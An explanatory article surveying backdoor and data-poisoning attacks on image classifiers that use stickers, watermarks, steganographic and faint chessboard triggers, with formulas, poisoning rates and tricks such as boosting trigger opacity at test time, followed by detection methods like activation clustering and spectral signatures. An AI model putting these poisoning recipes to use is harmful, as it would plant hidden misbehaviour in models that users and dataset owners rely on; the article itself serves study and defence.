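# Backdoor and data-poisoning attacks that use watermarks and other small image artifacts

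## What a trigger is and how a training image reaches the model

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one class from a fixed list, for instance "stop sign" or "speed limit". The model receives the picture as a grid of brightness values, computes a probability for each class, and returns the class with the highest probability. Developers gather pictures, label each with its correct class, and run a training procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) so that its answers match the labels as often as possible.

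Training adjusts a model only to match the labels. The procedure has no information about which pixels belong to the object and which belong to something else, such as a price tag stuck on it. If a small logo appears in most pictures of one class and hardly anywhere else, the logo predicts the label, and a model that relies on it will score well on those pictures. An artifact is a mark, such as a logo, sticker, tag or watermark, that is visible in the picture but is not part of the object the model should name. An artifact is a trigger for a given model if its presence makes that model give a particular output.

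Data poisoning is the deliberate way to create a trigger. NIST (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses the term in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning for any attack in which an adversary inserts or modifies some of the training examples. The purpose can be to ruin the model for everyone, or to get a handful of chosen pictures misread, or to plant a backdoor: a learned rule that changes the output when the trigger is present and leaves other inputs unaffected. Tang, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Did You Train on My Dataset?*, write a backdoored model as

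y = g(x)·h(x) + f(x)·(1 − h(x))

Here f is the ordinary classifier, h(x) equals 1 if the picture x contains the trigger and 0 if it does not, and g is the attacker's rule, which in the usual case returns one fixed class, the target class. The formula is a simplification, since a real network has no separate part that computes h. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) point out in *BadNets* that an attacker could easily add a second network to detect the trigger, but that the user normally fixes the architecture. The same weights therefore have to both classify the picture and detect the trigger.

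According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and test data. The attacker gets the mark into the training process, and later adds it to the image that the model is meant to misread. A model can also learn to misread images that carry a mark from ordinary data that nobody tampered with, in which case the attacker only has to add the mark to the test image.

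### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

Experiments on backdoors report two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of test images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class once the experimenter has added the trigger. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, define it as

ASR = Pr[ C(S(x)) = y_target | y ≠ y_target ]

where S stamps the trigger onto the test image x, C gives the model's answer and y is the true class. The condition after the bar matters more than it may seem to. Pictures that really belong to the target class would land there with or without a trigger. In a test set of ten equally large classes, leaving them in gives an accurate model with no backdoor at all a "success rate" of about 10%. Not every definition spells out the exclusion: Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *LoRA as Oracle*, simply take the fraction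 of triggered test inputs that the model classifies as the target.

In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), Chen, Liu and colleagues studied face recognition and counted a prediction only if the model gave it a probability above 0.85, because a system controlling a door lock would need that much confidence. They also measured how often the attack succeeded with a wrong trigger. That rate should be zero, because if any pair of glasses opens the door, the trigger does not work as a secret key.

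Clean accuracy is the accuracy on test images without the trigger. Attackers care about it because their victims check it. In Gu and colleagues' setting, the user tests the delivered model on held-out images and rejects it if its accuracy is below a set threshold. Those images do not contain the trigger, so a backdoored model can pass. Neither clean accuracy nor attack success rate means much alone. A model that labels every image "stop sign" has an attack success rate of 100% when that is the target class, but its clean accuracy is 10% if the test set has ten equally common classes.

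Papers also report a poisoning rate, which *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) defines as the number of poisoned images divided by the size of the whole training set. Some papers divide by the size of the target class instead. With 50,000 training images in ten equal classes, 500 poisoned images give a rate of 1% under the first definition and 10% under the second.

### What different attackers can control

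How strong an attack can be depends on which parts of the process the attacker can touch.

| The attacker controls | Who this could be | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Images but not labels | Someone whose pictures other people collect and label | The label, so each poisoned picture has to fit its class |
| Labels but not images | A labelling contractor | The pixels of the training pictures |
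| Images and labels | The publisher of a ready-made dataset, or an insider on the data team | The model and the training procedure |
| The whole training run | A cloud service that trains models for customers | The customer's choice of architecture and private test pictures |

An attacker who controls both images and labels can add the trigger to pictures of any class and change their labels to the target class. This is a relabelled attack, often called "dirty-label" in the literature. Control of images and labels remains the standard assumption. For example, *SCR* (2026), which proposes a method for finding poisoned samples, assumes a malicious contributor who alters images and, where the attack needs it, labels, but has no control over the model or its training. The weakness of a relabelled attack is that a person who compares the picture with its label can see the mismatch.

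An attacker who doesn't control the labels must use a clean-label attack, in which every poisoned image keeps a label that fits its content. NIST notes that such attacks typically need more poisoned samples but rest on a more realistic assumption. They need more samples because the content of each image already predicts its label. In a marked picture of a dog labeled "dog", for example, the model can predict the label from the dog, so learning the mark improves its prediction very little.

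An attacker can plant a visual trigger by changing only the training labels, even if no training image contains the trigger. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) takes one such attack, FLIP, as its threat model. FLIP chooses labels so that training moves the model's weights along much the same path as images containing the trigger would have.

Whoever runs the training can do all of this and more, including setting the weights by hand. Li, Jiang and colleagues observe that an attack that works for someone who only supplies data also works for the operator of the training platform. Defences carry over in the opposite direction, since a user who also holds the data can still use a check that needs only the finished model. A user who bought the finished model cannot clean a dataset they never see.

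Someone who posts pictures on the web controls the images but, in the simplest case, not their labels. An annotator assigns the label, and the person posting also does not choose who downloads the picture or how the developer crops it. *3S-Attack* (2025) describes an attacker who publishes poisoned images online and waits for a victim to collect them, and contrasts this with a third-party collection or labelling service, which has more control. NIST gives a parallel from malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, but antivirus signatures or other outside methods supply its label. The person posting may also control the label if the collector takes it from text around the picture, such as a caption or tag, which that person usually writes.

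An attacker who posts images on the web also knows very little about the model or its other training data. Chen and colleagues likewise assumed an attacker with no knowledge of either. But their attacker sets the labels, and their example is an insider on a company's data team, so their results do not transfer directly to someone who can only post images. Such mismatches between papers are common. *SoK* (2025), a study of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, describes threat models ranging from full access to indirect influence, but its experiments do not follow a specific one.

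### Stamping a mark onto a picture

Stickers and visible watermarks come from the same operation. Take a picture x and an image t of the mark, laid out at the same size, and mix them pixel by pixel:

x' = (1 − α)x + αt

The opacity α is a number between 0 and 1 that can differ at each pixel. Suppose a pixel in the photograph has brightness 200 and the mark has brightness 40 at that spot. With α = 1 the result is 40, and the mark completely hides the photograph there. With α = 0.2 the result is 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 40 = 168, which is slightly darker than the original. With α = 0 the pixel stays at 200. A solid sticker has α = 1 across its area and 0 everywhere else. A faint watermark might have α = 0.2 along the strokes of its lettering and 0 between them.

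Researchers arrived at this formula from two sides in the same year. Chen and colleagues used it for attacks and showed that a pair of glasses pasted solidly onto a face and a cartoon blended over a whole photograph are two settings of one expression. Dekel, Rubinstein and colleagues (2017), in *On the Effectiveness of Visible Watermarks*, used it to describe the logos that stock-photo agencies lay over their previews. Those logos are usually translucent at every pixel, so anyone who knows the mark and its opacity can solve for the original picture:

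x = (x' − αt) / (1 − α)

Under a solid sticker, the denominator is zero, so the original pixels cannot be recovered. Papers use different notation for the same operation. Tang and colleagues, for instance, use a mask m for the position of a patch and λ for its transparency, which is equivalent to setting α = m(1 − λ).

Chen and colleagues suggest that attackers use a low opacity (α) for the mark in the training images, where a person might notice it, and a high opacity at test time. They recommend the higher test opacity because they found that it makes the attack more successful.

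The formula does not cover some triggers. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) lists patches and blended patterns, but also geometric warps, which bend the image without adding anything to it, and real accessories that a person wears in front of the camera.

### Three things called a watermark

The most familiar watermark is the visible kind, a semi-transparent name or logo placed over a photograph to discourage copying. Dekel and colleagues point out that agencies put similar versions of a logo on many millions of previews, in a fixed relative position in every stock collection they looked at. A few hundred marked images were enough for their algorithm to reconstruct the logo and remove it. A classifier can also learn a pattern that repeats so exactly.

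"Watermark" can also mean an invisible signal that software can read, embedded in an image, audio or video file, typically to establish copyright. The same embedding techniques can produce triggers. Li, Jiang and colleagues describe an attack that uses steganography, the hiding of data inside an image, to generate an invisible trigger. Because the trigger differs from picture to picture, no single t in the stamping formula describes it.

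In its remaining sense, "watermark" refers to a model's behaviour. The owner of a dataset plants a backdoor in it to prove later that somebody trained on it. In the method of Tang and colleagues, the owner picks a target class, slightly perturbs a small portion of its pictures so that their normal features become less useful, adds a secret trigger and publishes the dataset with every label intact. The owner can then run a statistical test on a suspect model to see whether the trigger raises the probability of the target class. This is a clean-label backdoor, and the "watermark" on the individual pictures may be just a coloured patch. The discussion below covers visible marks and embedded signals that act as triggers.

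### From the file to the model

A mark in an image file has to reach the model in recognisable form, and ordinary image preparation routinely changes a mark's location and appearance. Li, Zhai and colleagues describe a trigger by these two properties, and the attack they tested depended on both. When they moved a 3 × 3 pixel square by two or three pixels on small test images, the attack success rate fell from 100% to below 50%.

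A training photograph of a fox might be 1,536 pixels wide and 1,024 high, with an agency's logo 40 pixels from the right and bottom edges. The logo is 160 pixels wide and 80 high. The model accepts only images of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size.

The training code first shrinks the photograph so that its shorter side is 256 pixels. This makes the picture 384 by 256 pixels and the logo 40 by 20. Thin, faint lettering may already have blurred into the fur.

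Next the code cuts out a 224-pixel square, at a new random position each time it uses the picture. Developers use this and other random changes, called augmentation, to keep the model from depending on one exact framing. For the fox, there are 161 possible horizontal positions and 33 vertical ones. About 2% of these squares contain the whole logo, and about 28% contain at least part of it. In the other 72%, the model trains on an unmarked fox under whatever label the file carries. Many training programs also vary the size of the cut and stretch the result to 224 pixels, so the logo changes size from one use to the next.

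The code then flips the square left to right half of the time, which moves any surviving piece of the logo to the left side and reverses its lettering.

At test time, the code skips the random steps. It shrinks the picture as before and keeps the central square, here cutting 80 pixels from the left and right and 16 from the top and bottom. The logo begins 50 pixels from the right edge, so the central crop always removes it. Random cropping in training can keep a model from learning a mark, and even if the model learns it, the central crop can keep it from having any effect at test time. A watermark across the middle of the photograph would survive both crops.

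Experiments on very small images often skip the central crop. For example, the pictures in CIFAR-10, a popular test set, are only 32 pixels square, and developers usually feed them to the model whole. An attack that succeeds on these uncropped pictures has not been tested against the crop that removed the fox's logo.

Users can add further steps. Li, Zhai and colleagues proposed flipping each test image, or shrinking it and padding the border, as a defence that needs little computation and works against triggers with a fixed position. To measure how well a trigger survives these changes, they compute the attack success rate on T(S(x)), where S stamps the trigger on the image and T then transforms it. The order also matters for ordinary cropping. An experimenter who stamps the finished 224-pixel square is testing a mark that no crop can remove. Testing what someone who uploads a picture could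 achieve requires stamping the original photograph.

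## How attackers planted small triggers, from 2017

In 2017 Gu and colleagues started with a trigger of one bright pixel in the bottom right corner of an image. A second version used a small pattern of bright pixels there. The images came from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in grey images of 28 by 28 pixels. That corner is dark in every ordinary MNIST image, so no clean digit could set off the backdoor by accident. They attacked a small convolutional network, which slides filters a few pixels wide across the image to find edges and other local patterns.

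The attackers copied a random share of the training images, added the trigger to the copies, gave them false labels and put them into the training set. Then they retrained the network on the combined set. In some runs they also had to adjust the training settings to bring the training error down, which only an attacker who runs the training can do.

In one version of the attack, tested on all 90 such pairs, marked images of one digit were labeled as one other digit. The error rate on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of an ordinary network, and at most 0.09% of marked images failed to get the attacker's label. In a harder version, each marked digit was labeled as the next digit, so a marked 3 became a 4. The network therefore had to recognize the digit as well as the bright pixel. It gave the attacker's label to more than 99% of marked images, and its average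 error on clean images was 0.48%, against 0.50% for the ordinary network.

The second experiment used photographs of US traffic signs and a network that locates a sign and then classifies it as a stop, speed-limit or warning sign. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note on the sign. Stop signs with a trigger were labeled "speed limit".

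| Trigger | Average accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | Marked stop signs classified as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary network) | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues stress that average accuracy barely changes, so the model would pass a user's accuracy check. But with the bomb trigger, accuracy on speed-limit signs fell by 12 points, and a user who checked each class separately might well have noticed.

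They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This was one photograph of one sign, so it shows that a physical trigger can work but gives little evidence of how often it does.

In the digit network, some first-layer filters responded specifically to the trigger. The traffic-sign network had no such filters, perhaps because the signs and their stickers appear at many sizes and angles, but three groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger was present. Gu and colleagues then retrained only the final layers on clean images of Swedish traffic signs, and these neurons still responded to the trigger, though the effect was now only a loss of accuracy. The retrained network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on marked ones, while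 a network derived from a model without a backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%.

### Faint patterns over a whole picture

Chen and colleagues trained a face-recognition model on around 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people. In one experiment, they blended a Hello Kitty cartoon over 115 face images at 2% opacity and labelled them as one target person. At that opacity, the overlay changes a pixel by at most 5 of 255 brightness levels. When they laid the cartoon over test faces at 20% opacity, the model assigned 83% of them to the target person. When they poisoned 577 images instead of 115, the figure was 99.89%.

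The 115 poisoned images were about 0.02% of the whole dataset. But the training code drew the same number of pictures of each person in every round, and an average person had only about 470, so the poisoned images made up around a fifth of the pictures under an average target's name.

A faint pattern can work because a network can add up evidence from many pixels. Suppose an overlay moves each pixel up or down by 3 levels in a fixed pattern. A filter that adds the pixels where the pattern goes up and subtracts them where it goes down collects 3N from the pattern over N pixels. The photograph also contributes to this sum, but at random. If its pixels varied independently with a typical spread of 50 levels, most of their contributions would cancel, leaving about 50√N. In a patch of 9 pixels, the pattern would contribute 27 and the photograph about 150, so the pattern would be lost. Over 10,000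 pixels, the pattern would contribute 30,000 and the photograph about 5,000, so the pattern would stand out. A solid sticker makes up for its small area by changing each pixel much more.

The shape of the pattern also matters, because neighbouring pixels in real photographs are strongly correlated. Chen and colleagues needed different opacities for different patterns. A random-noise pattern required 20% opacity in training to work well with 115 images, although people found it harder to notice than the cartoon at the same opacity. Its attack success rate was 1.83% at a test opacity of 10%, 53.74% at 20% and 97.43% at 50%.

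The trigger's area seemed to matter when Chen and colleagues used glasses. They drew the glasses onto training faces at 20% opacity and tested with opaque ones. With 57 poisoned images, medium or large purple sunglasses gave a success rate above 90%. Large black-framed reading glasses gave 7.25%, and needed about ten times as many images to reach a similar rate. Chen and colleagues suggest that the sunglasses are easier to learn because they cover more of the face. The two pairs also differ in colour, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of area.

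Real glasses worn in front of a camera were less reliable triggers. Digitally edited images were not enough, so Chen and colleagues had to add real photographs of people wearing the glasses to the training set. With 40 poisoned images, sunglasses triggered the backdoor in every test photograph of two of the five volunteers. For the other three, the attack failed on some photographs even with 200 poisoned images.

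### Why a network learns the trigger

Both attacks relabelled the poisoned images. For example, a picture of a cat with a sticker on it might be labelled "bird". Early in training, the model detects whiskers and fur and gives "bird" a low probability p, say 0.01. Training then raises the score for "bird", and with the usual loss function the size of that push is 1 − p, here 0.99. The push strengthens the link between "bird" and everything the model detects in the picture, including the whiskers, fur and sticker.

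Training on the mislabeled cats also links whiskers and fur to "bird", but the thousands of unmarked cats labeled "cat" in the training set reverse that link. The sticker stays linked to "bird" because every image that contains it has that label. Its weight grows until it exceeds the combined weight of the cat's features. The attacker needs this because, at test time, the sticker has to override the content of a picture the model would otherwise classify correctly.

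If the attacker instead puts the sticker on a bird and leaves the label unchanged, the model already gives "bird" a probability of perhaps 0.98 based on the wings and beak. The push is therefore 0.02, about a fiftieth of what it was. The model also never trains on an image in which the sticker has to outweigh contrary evidence. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) tested this approach in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* by stamping a black-and-white corner pattern on correctly labelled images from CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images in each of its ten classes. Even when they marked a quarter of the target class, or 1,250 images, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten possible target classes.

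### Poison Frogs

A year earlier, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, had described a narrower attack that poisons training data with correctly labeled images. The attacker wants the model to misclassify one particular image and cannot alter that image at test time, so there is no reusable trigger.

The attacker picks the image to be misread, t, for instance an airplane, and a base image b from another class, for instance a frog. The poisoned image is the x that minimises

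‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

where f(x) is the list of numbers that the network computes just before its final classification. The first term pulls these internal features toward those of the airplane, and the second keeps the pixels close to the frog. A person who sees the result labels it "frog", correctly. If training then teaches the model to classify that region of its feature space as "frog", the airplane, which lies in the same region, goes with it.

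A single poisoned image was enough for an attack to succeed when only the last layer was trained and the earlier layers stayed fixed. In 1,099 trials with images of dogs and fish, every attack succeeded, and average accuracy on other images dropped by 0.2 points. Shafahi and colleagues explain that this setting was unusually favourable to the attacker because the last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 images to fit, so it could fit every image, including the poisoned one.

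A single poisoned image failed when all of the network's layers could learn. The network changed its early layers until the altered frog had frog-like features again, while the airplane's position in feature space did not change. Shafahi and colleagues then added a step they called watermarking. Before optimising each poisoned image, they blended in a faint copy of the target image at 20% or 30% opacity. The poisoned images then contained pixels from the target, so the network had more trouble distinguishing them from it. With 50 poisoned dog images, made from different base pictures, about 60% of attacks on a chosen bird image succeeded. Lower opacity reduced the success rate. The attack failed if the watermark, the optimisation or the variety of base pictures was left out.

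These results came from a small network with 74.5% clean accuracy. Its training started from pretrained weights, which the attacker knew. Later work relaxed both conditions. Zhu (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, made poisoned images that also work on models the attacker does not know. *MetaPoison* (2020) reports the first successful clean-label poisoning of deep networks trained from scratch.

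### Making the content harder to learn

Turner and colleagues wanted a trigger that would work on any image, so they made the content of the poisoned images a worse predictor of the label while keeping it recognisable to a person.

They tried two ways of doing this. The first used a generative network, which turns a short list of numbers into an image. They found the lists that reproduce, say, a frog and a horse, and moved a fifth of the way from one to the other, which gives a slightly blurred frog. The second used adversarial perturbation, a small change to the pixels that another, already trained model finds as confusing as possible:

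maximise L(x′, y) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here L is that model's loss on the correct label y, and ε limits the total change. Turner and colleagues settled on ε = 300, which would change each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by about 5 brightness levels if spread evenly. After either change, they stamped the trigger on the image and kept the true label.

The second method worked better, exceeding a 50% attack success rate for half of the target classes with a fully visible trigger and only 75 poisoned images. Turner and colleagues suspect that the blurred images left the model too little to learn from besides the trigger. A model trained on them may learn to follow the trigger only when the image has little other content, and then ignore it on a sharp test image. A test with random noise supports this explanation, because adding a little noise to the poisoned images made the attack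 stronger, while adding a lot made it weaker. The content has to be present but hard to classify, so that the model learns to give the trigger enough weight to override it.

They also checked what the model had learned. Its loss on poisoned training images was low, but when they removed the trigger from the same images, the loss stayed high throughout training. The model had relied on the trigger to fit these images and had learned little from their content. When they poisoned all 5,000 images of the target class, the model failed to recognise that class at all without the trigger, which exposes the attack.

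A black-and-white pattern in the corner is easy to spot, so Turner and colleagues then made it fainter by raising or lowering the brightness of the existing pixels by 16, 32 or 64 levels out of 255. With "dog" as the target class, these faint triggers failed with 75 poisoned images (1.5% of the class) but worked with about 300 or more (6%). With about 300 images, stronger triggers worked better up to 64 levels, and full contrast worked about as well as 64.

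The attacker can still use a bold trigger at test time, as Chen and colleagues had done. Turner and colleagues trained models on the 16-level version, repeated in all four corners so that random cropping would not remove it. Whenever the faint trigger worked more than 20% of the time, the full-contrast trigger worked almost 100% of the time. So a low success rate for a faint trigger is weak evidence that a model is safe from a bolder copy of it.

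### Size, opacity, colour and poisoning rate

By 2020 researchers had planted triggers in so many datasets, with so many settings, that their results were hard to compare. Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, ran relabelled attacks on three network architectures and two datasets, CIFAR-10 and a set of flower photographs. The first trigger was a solid black square that covered about 1% of the image, in a fixed or random place. The second was a pattern of faint vertical bands that follow a sine wave, overlaid at 10% opacity. The third was a "low-variance" pattern, overlaid at 50% opacity and built from components along which the images in the dataset differ little. For both overlays, they chose the highest opacity at which the change was not obvious to a viewer.

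The squares worked best on the flower photographs, while the bands and the fixed square worked best on CIFAR-10. Several combinations of trigger and architecture had success rates above 60%, but rates varied widely, and NasNet-Mobile, one of the three architectures, was much more resistant on the flowers. A success rate measured on one network is therefore weak evidence about another. Truong and colleagues poisoned 10% of the target class, which on the flowers is about 2% of the whole training set. Briefly training the networks further on clean images removed most of the effect without hurting accuracy, although one architecture still misclassified almost 20% of images with the square.

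Abad, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 11,120 backdoored models for *A Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Trigger Characteristics in Image Classification*. This was needed because the earlier papers they surveyed on relabelled attacks used patches ranging from a single pixel to a quarter of the image, and poisoning rates from 0.5% to 50%. They varied the size, position and colour of a patch, as well as the poisoning rate, on four architectures pretrained on other images. Patch size mattered more than the poisoning rate. As in the earlier study, the architecture also mattered, and AlexNet, the oldest of the four, was the most resistant.

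The effect of a trigger's colour is harder to determine because it depends on the image underneath. A white pixel stands out in the corner of an MNIST digit image, which is always dark, but would disappear in a bright sky. A white mark therefore has an advantage in tests on MNIST that it would not have on ordinary photographs.

The finding about poisoning rate makes sense once the rate is high enough. When Turner and colleagues repeated the original relabelled attack on CIFAR-10, 75 poisoned images out of 50,000, or 0.15%, were sufficient. A study that starts at several percent is already past the point where more images help much. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, provide a recent example. They put a white square of 3 by 3 pixels in the bottom right corner of images from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing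 pictures, and changed the labels to the target class. They trained on 8,000 images and measured these attack success rates:

| Dataset and model | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned | 20% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 98.56% | 98.89% | 98.84% |
| MNIST, linear support vector machine | 99.61% | 99.56% | 99.56% |
| MNIST, random forest | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 96.67% | 98.83% | 98.67% |
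| Fashion-MNIST, linear support vector machine | 99.28% | 99.50% | 99.39% |
| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 99.22% | 100% | 100% |

Using four times as many poisoned images made almost no difference. Clean accuracy also fell only slightly, by at most 3.3 points, for the support vector machine on Fashion-MNIST at 20%.

None of these models is a neural network. Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine give each pixel a weight for each class and add up the results, and the random forest is a collection of decision trees. They all learn the trigger, which shows that even a simple model can learn to link a fixed mark to a false label. A linear model can do this with nine pixel weights. Because the mark is fixed, the experiment gives only limited evidence about photographs, where the mark's position and size may vary.

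### Triggers made with invisible watermarks

The simplest way to embed an invisible watermark is to overwrite the lowest bit of each pixel value, which changes the pixel's brightness by at most one level. If the hidden message is always the same, every image has the same arrangement of odd and even values, which serves as a fixed trigger.

SSBA, an attack that Abad and colleagues test, replaces this fixed arrangement with a trained network. This network, the encoder, hides a short text chosen by the attacker in a picture by changing the picture slightly. A second network, the decoder, can read the text from the changed picture. The encoder adapts the changes to each picture, so poisoned images do not share a pattern of pixels. SSBA is otherwise an ordinary relabelled attack.

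A classifier can learn this trigger even though it looks different in every image. The decoder reads the same text from all of the poisoned images, so they must have something in common that a network can detect, and training on the false labels strongly pushes the classifier to find it. The attacker has to run the encoder on each image at test time, so a printed sticker can't serve as the trigger.

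The original SSBA experiments poisoned between 2% and 10% of the training set, according to the survey by Abad and colleagues. These rates are well above the 0.15% that was enough for a visible corner pattern on CIFAR-10, but the experimenters chose them, and lower rates might also have worked.

### A fixed checkerboard in 2026

*Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent attack that makes the trigger easier to learn, rather than making the content harder to learn as Turner and colleagues did. The trigger is a faint chessboard pattern over the whole image, with squares one pixel wide. The attacker makes alternating pixels slightly brighter and slightly darker, and keeps every label correct.

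The choice of pattern comes from a calculation. Write the trigger as a strength α times a pattern δ whose values lie between −1 and 1. Yang and colleagues measure how far adding it shifts a collection of photographs relative to the ordinary variation among them:

separation = (α²/2) · δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ

The matrix Σ records how the pixel values of photographs vary together. Its inverse, Σ⁻¹, gives a large weight to patterns that photographs rarely contain, so a faint change of that kind stands out. The attacker doesn't have the victim's photographs and cannot calculate Σ, but neighbouring pixels tend to be alike in nearly all photographs. Under a simple model of this tendency, the best pattern is the one with the largest differences between neighbours, which is a chessboard, where every pixel is the opposite of the pixels beside, above and below it.

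On CIFAR-10, a chessboard trigger that changed pixels by 10 levels out of 255 had an attack success rate of 95.72% with 20 poisoned images, which is 0.04% of the training set and 0.4% of the target class. A single poisoned image gave 74.41%. Models trained on clean data assigned at most 5.2% of the marked images to the target class, so the poisoning caused the high success rates. Turner and colleagues' attack, held to the same 20 images and the same limit on pixel changes, reached 0.57%. The comparison puts their attack at a disadvantage, because they had already found that a faint trigger needs about 300 images. Their faint pattern changed 9 pixels in a corner, while the chessboard changes all 1,024.

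Larger photographs required far more poisoned images. On a 100-class part of ImageNet, with images of 224 by 224 pixels and a change of 16 levels, Yang and colleagues poisoned 520 images and reached an attack success rate of 83.76%. Those 520 images are 0.4% of the training set but 40% of the target class, which is a lot for an outsider to get into a dataset. With 460 images, the success rate fell to 59.23%. Making the pattern 1.5 times as strong at test time as in training raised the success rate with 520 images to 98.14%.

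The attack's success again depended on the network's architecture. With 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, the attack succeeded 89% to 99% of the time against four convolutional networks, but 35.77% of the time against ViT-Small, a transformer, which divides the image into patches and compares them with one another. Yang and colleagues suggest that transformers need more data to learn anything from scratch, including a backdoor. On ImageNet photographs, the attack succeeded 79.21% of the time against Swin-T, a transformer that had already been trained on a large image collection. This was close to the rate for the convolutional networks on the same dataset.

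The calculation explains why the chessboard stands out from photographs, but as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't prove that a network will learn it faster than any other pattern. Truong and colleagues based their low-variance trigger on a similar idea, but a plain black square outperformed it on both of their datasets. A one-pixel chessboard is also easier to erase than a sticker. If software halves the size of a picture by averaging each block of four pixels, the two brighter pixels in each block cancel out the two darker ones.

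## Searching data and models for an unknown trigger, from 2018

A defender who suspects a particular logo can add it to clean pictures and see whether the model's answers change. Neither this test nor scanning images for a known shape works when the trigger is unknown, since triggers range from a single pixel to a faint cartoon over the whole picture. From 2018 on, researchers instead looked for the effects that a trigger has inside a model or on its answers. Some of their methods need the training images, while others need only the finished model and some clean pictures.

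### Sorting the training images into groups

A backdoored model may classify both an ordinary speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a sticker as "speed limit", but for different reasons. It detects the features of a speed-limit sign in the first image, and the features of a stop sign together with the sticker in the second. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reasoned that this difference should appear in the model's internal features just before the final classification. Their method, activation clustering, requires the training images, their labels and the means to train a model, but no images verified as clean.

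The defender trains a model on the suspect data, including any poisoned images, then runs every training image through the model and records its internal features. For each class, the defender compresses each image's features to ten numbers and divides the images into two groups with k-means. This algorithm picks two centres, assigns each image to the nearer one, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. If an attacker has put marked stop signs into the speed-limit class, those images should end up in a separate group.

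But k-means returns two groups even when a class is clean. The most reliable way to tell whether a group was poisoned was to train a new model without it, then have that model classify the images left out. Let l be the number of these images classified as the label they carry, and p the number classified as the most common other class. If l/p is below 1, the defender treats the group as poisoned. The new model has never been trained on the trigger, so it classifies a marked stop sign as a stop sign despite its false label. In the experiments, poisoned groups had ratios of at most 0.13 and clean groups at least 3.54. Because the check detects wrong labels, it is suited to attacks that relabel the poisoned images.

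Chen, Carvalho and colleagues also tried checks that don't require training a new model, but the results were less clear. One check compares the sizes of the two groups that k-means finds in a class. With 15% poison, the groups held 15% and 85% of the images, whereas clean classes usually split more evenly. But the most uneven clean classes split 30 to 70, close to the 29 to 71 split of a class of warning signs with 30% poison. Another check uses the silhouette score, which is high if images lie much closer to their own group than to the other. Clean classes scored between 0.07 and 0.11. Most poisoned classes scored higher, but the warning signs scored 0.09 both with and without poison.

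On MNIST, with 10% of the data poisoned, the method sorted 99.97% of the images correctly. Clustering the raw pixels sorted only 58.6% correctly, so the separation comes from what the model has learned. In a harder test, the researchers merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and added marked 4s, 5s and 6s to it. The method still sorted 99.9% of the images correctly, although the two groups could easily have followed the differences between the digits instead. According to the researchers, the model must learn to tell a 4 from a 7, but after the merger it no longer has to tell a 7 from an 8.

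These image tests used bold marks on small pictures, and poisoned images made up at least 10% of the target class. On the traffic signs, the attack itself failed at 10% or less. Images with fainter marks are harder to separate from clean ones. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) cites the one-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 as a case where the features of poisoned and clean images overlap too much.

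Natural backdoors also cause trouble. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes a search for triggers in models that nobody had poisoned. The researchers then added images with these triggers to sets of clean images. The mixed sets had silhouette scores no higher than those of the clean sets, and many clean sets looked more suspicious than the mixed ones.

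### Scoring each image

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also worked with the training images and a model trained on them, but they gave each image a score instead of putting it in a group:

τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²

Here R(xᵢ) is the list of internal features of image i, R̄ is the average of these lists over all images with the same label, and v is the direction along which the features of that class vary most. To find v, the defender subtracts the average from every list, stacks the results as the rows of a matrix and computes the matrix's first right singular vector. The defender assumes that, in a poisoned class, the trigger causes more variation than anything else.

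Suppose a class has ten images, two of them poisoned, and the model computes two numbers for each. The first describes an ordinary feature, such as which way a bird faces, and is +1 for five images and −1 for the other five, with one poisoned image in each half. The second responds to the trigger and is 0 for clean images and 5 for poisoned ones. The class average is (0, 1). After the defender subtracts it, the second number is −1 for clean images and 4 for poisoned ones. The squares of the first number add up to 10, and those of the second to 8 × 1 + 2 × 16 = 40. The class therefore varies most along the second number, so v = (0, 1). Clean images score (−1)² = 1 and poisoned images score 4² = 16.

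If the model responded to the trigger with 2 instead of 5, the squares of the second number would add up to only 6.4. The class would then vary most in which way the birds face, so v would be (1, 0). All ten images would score 1, and the score would not reveal which ones were poisoned.

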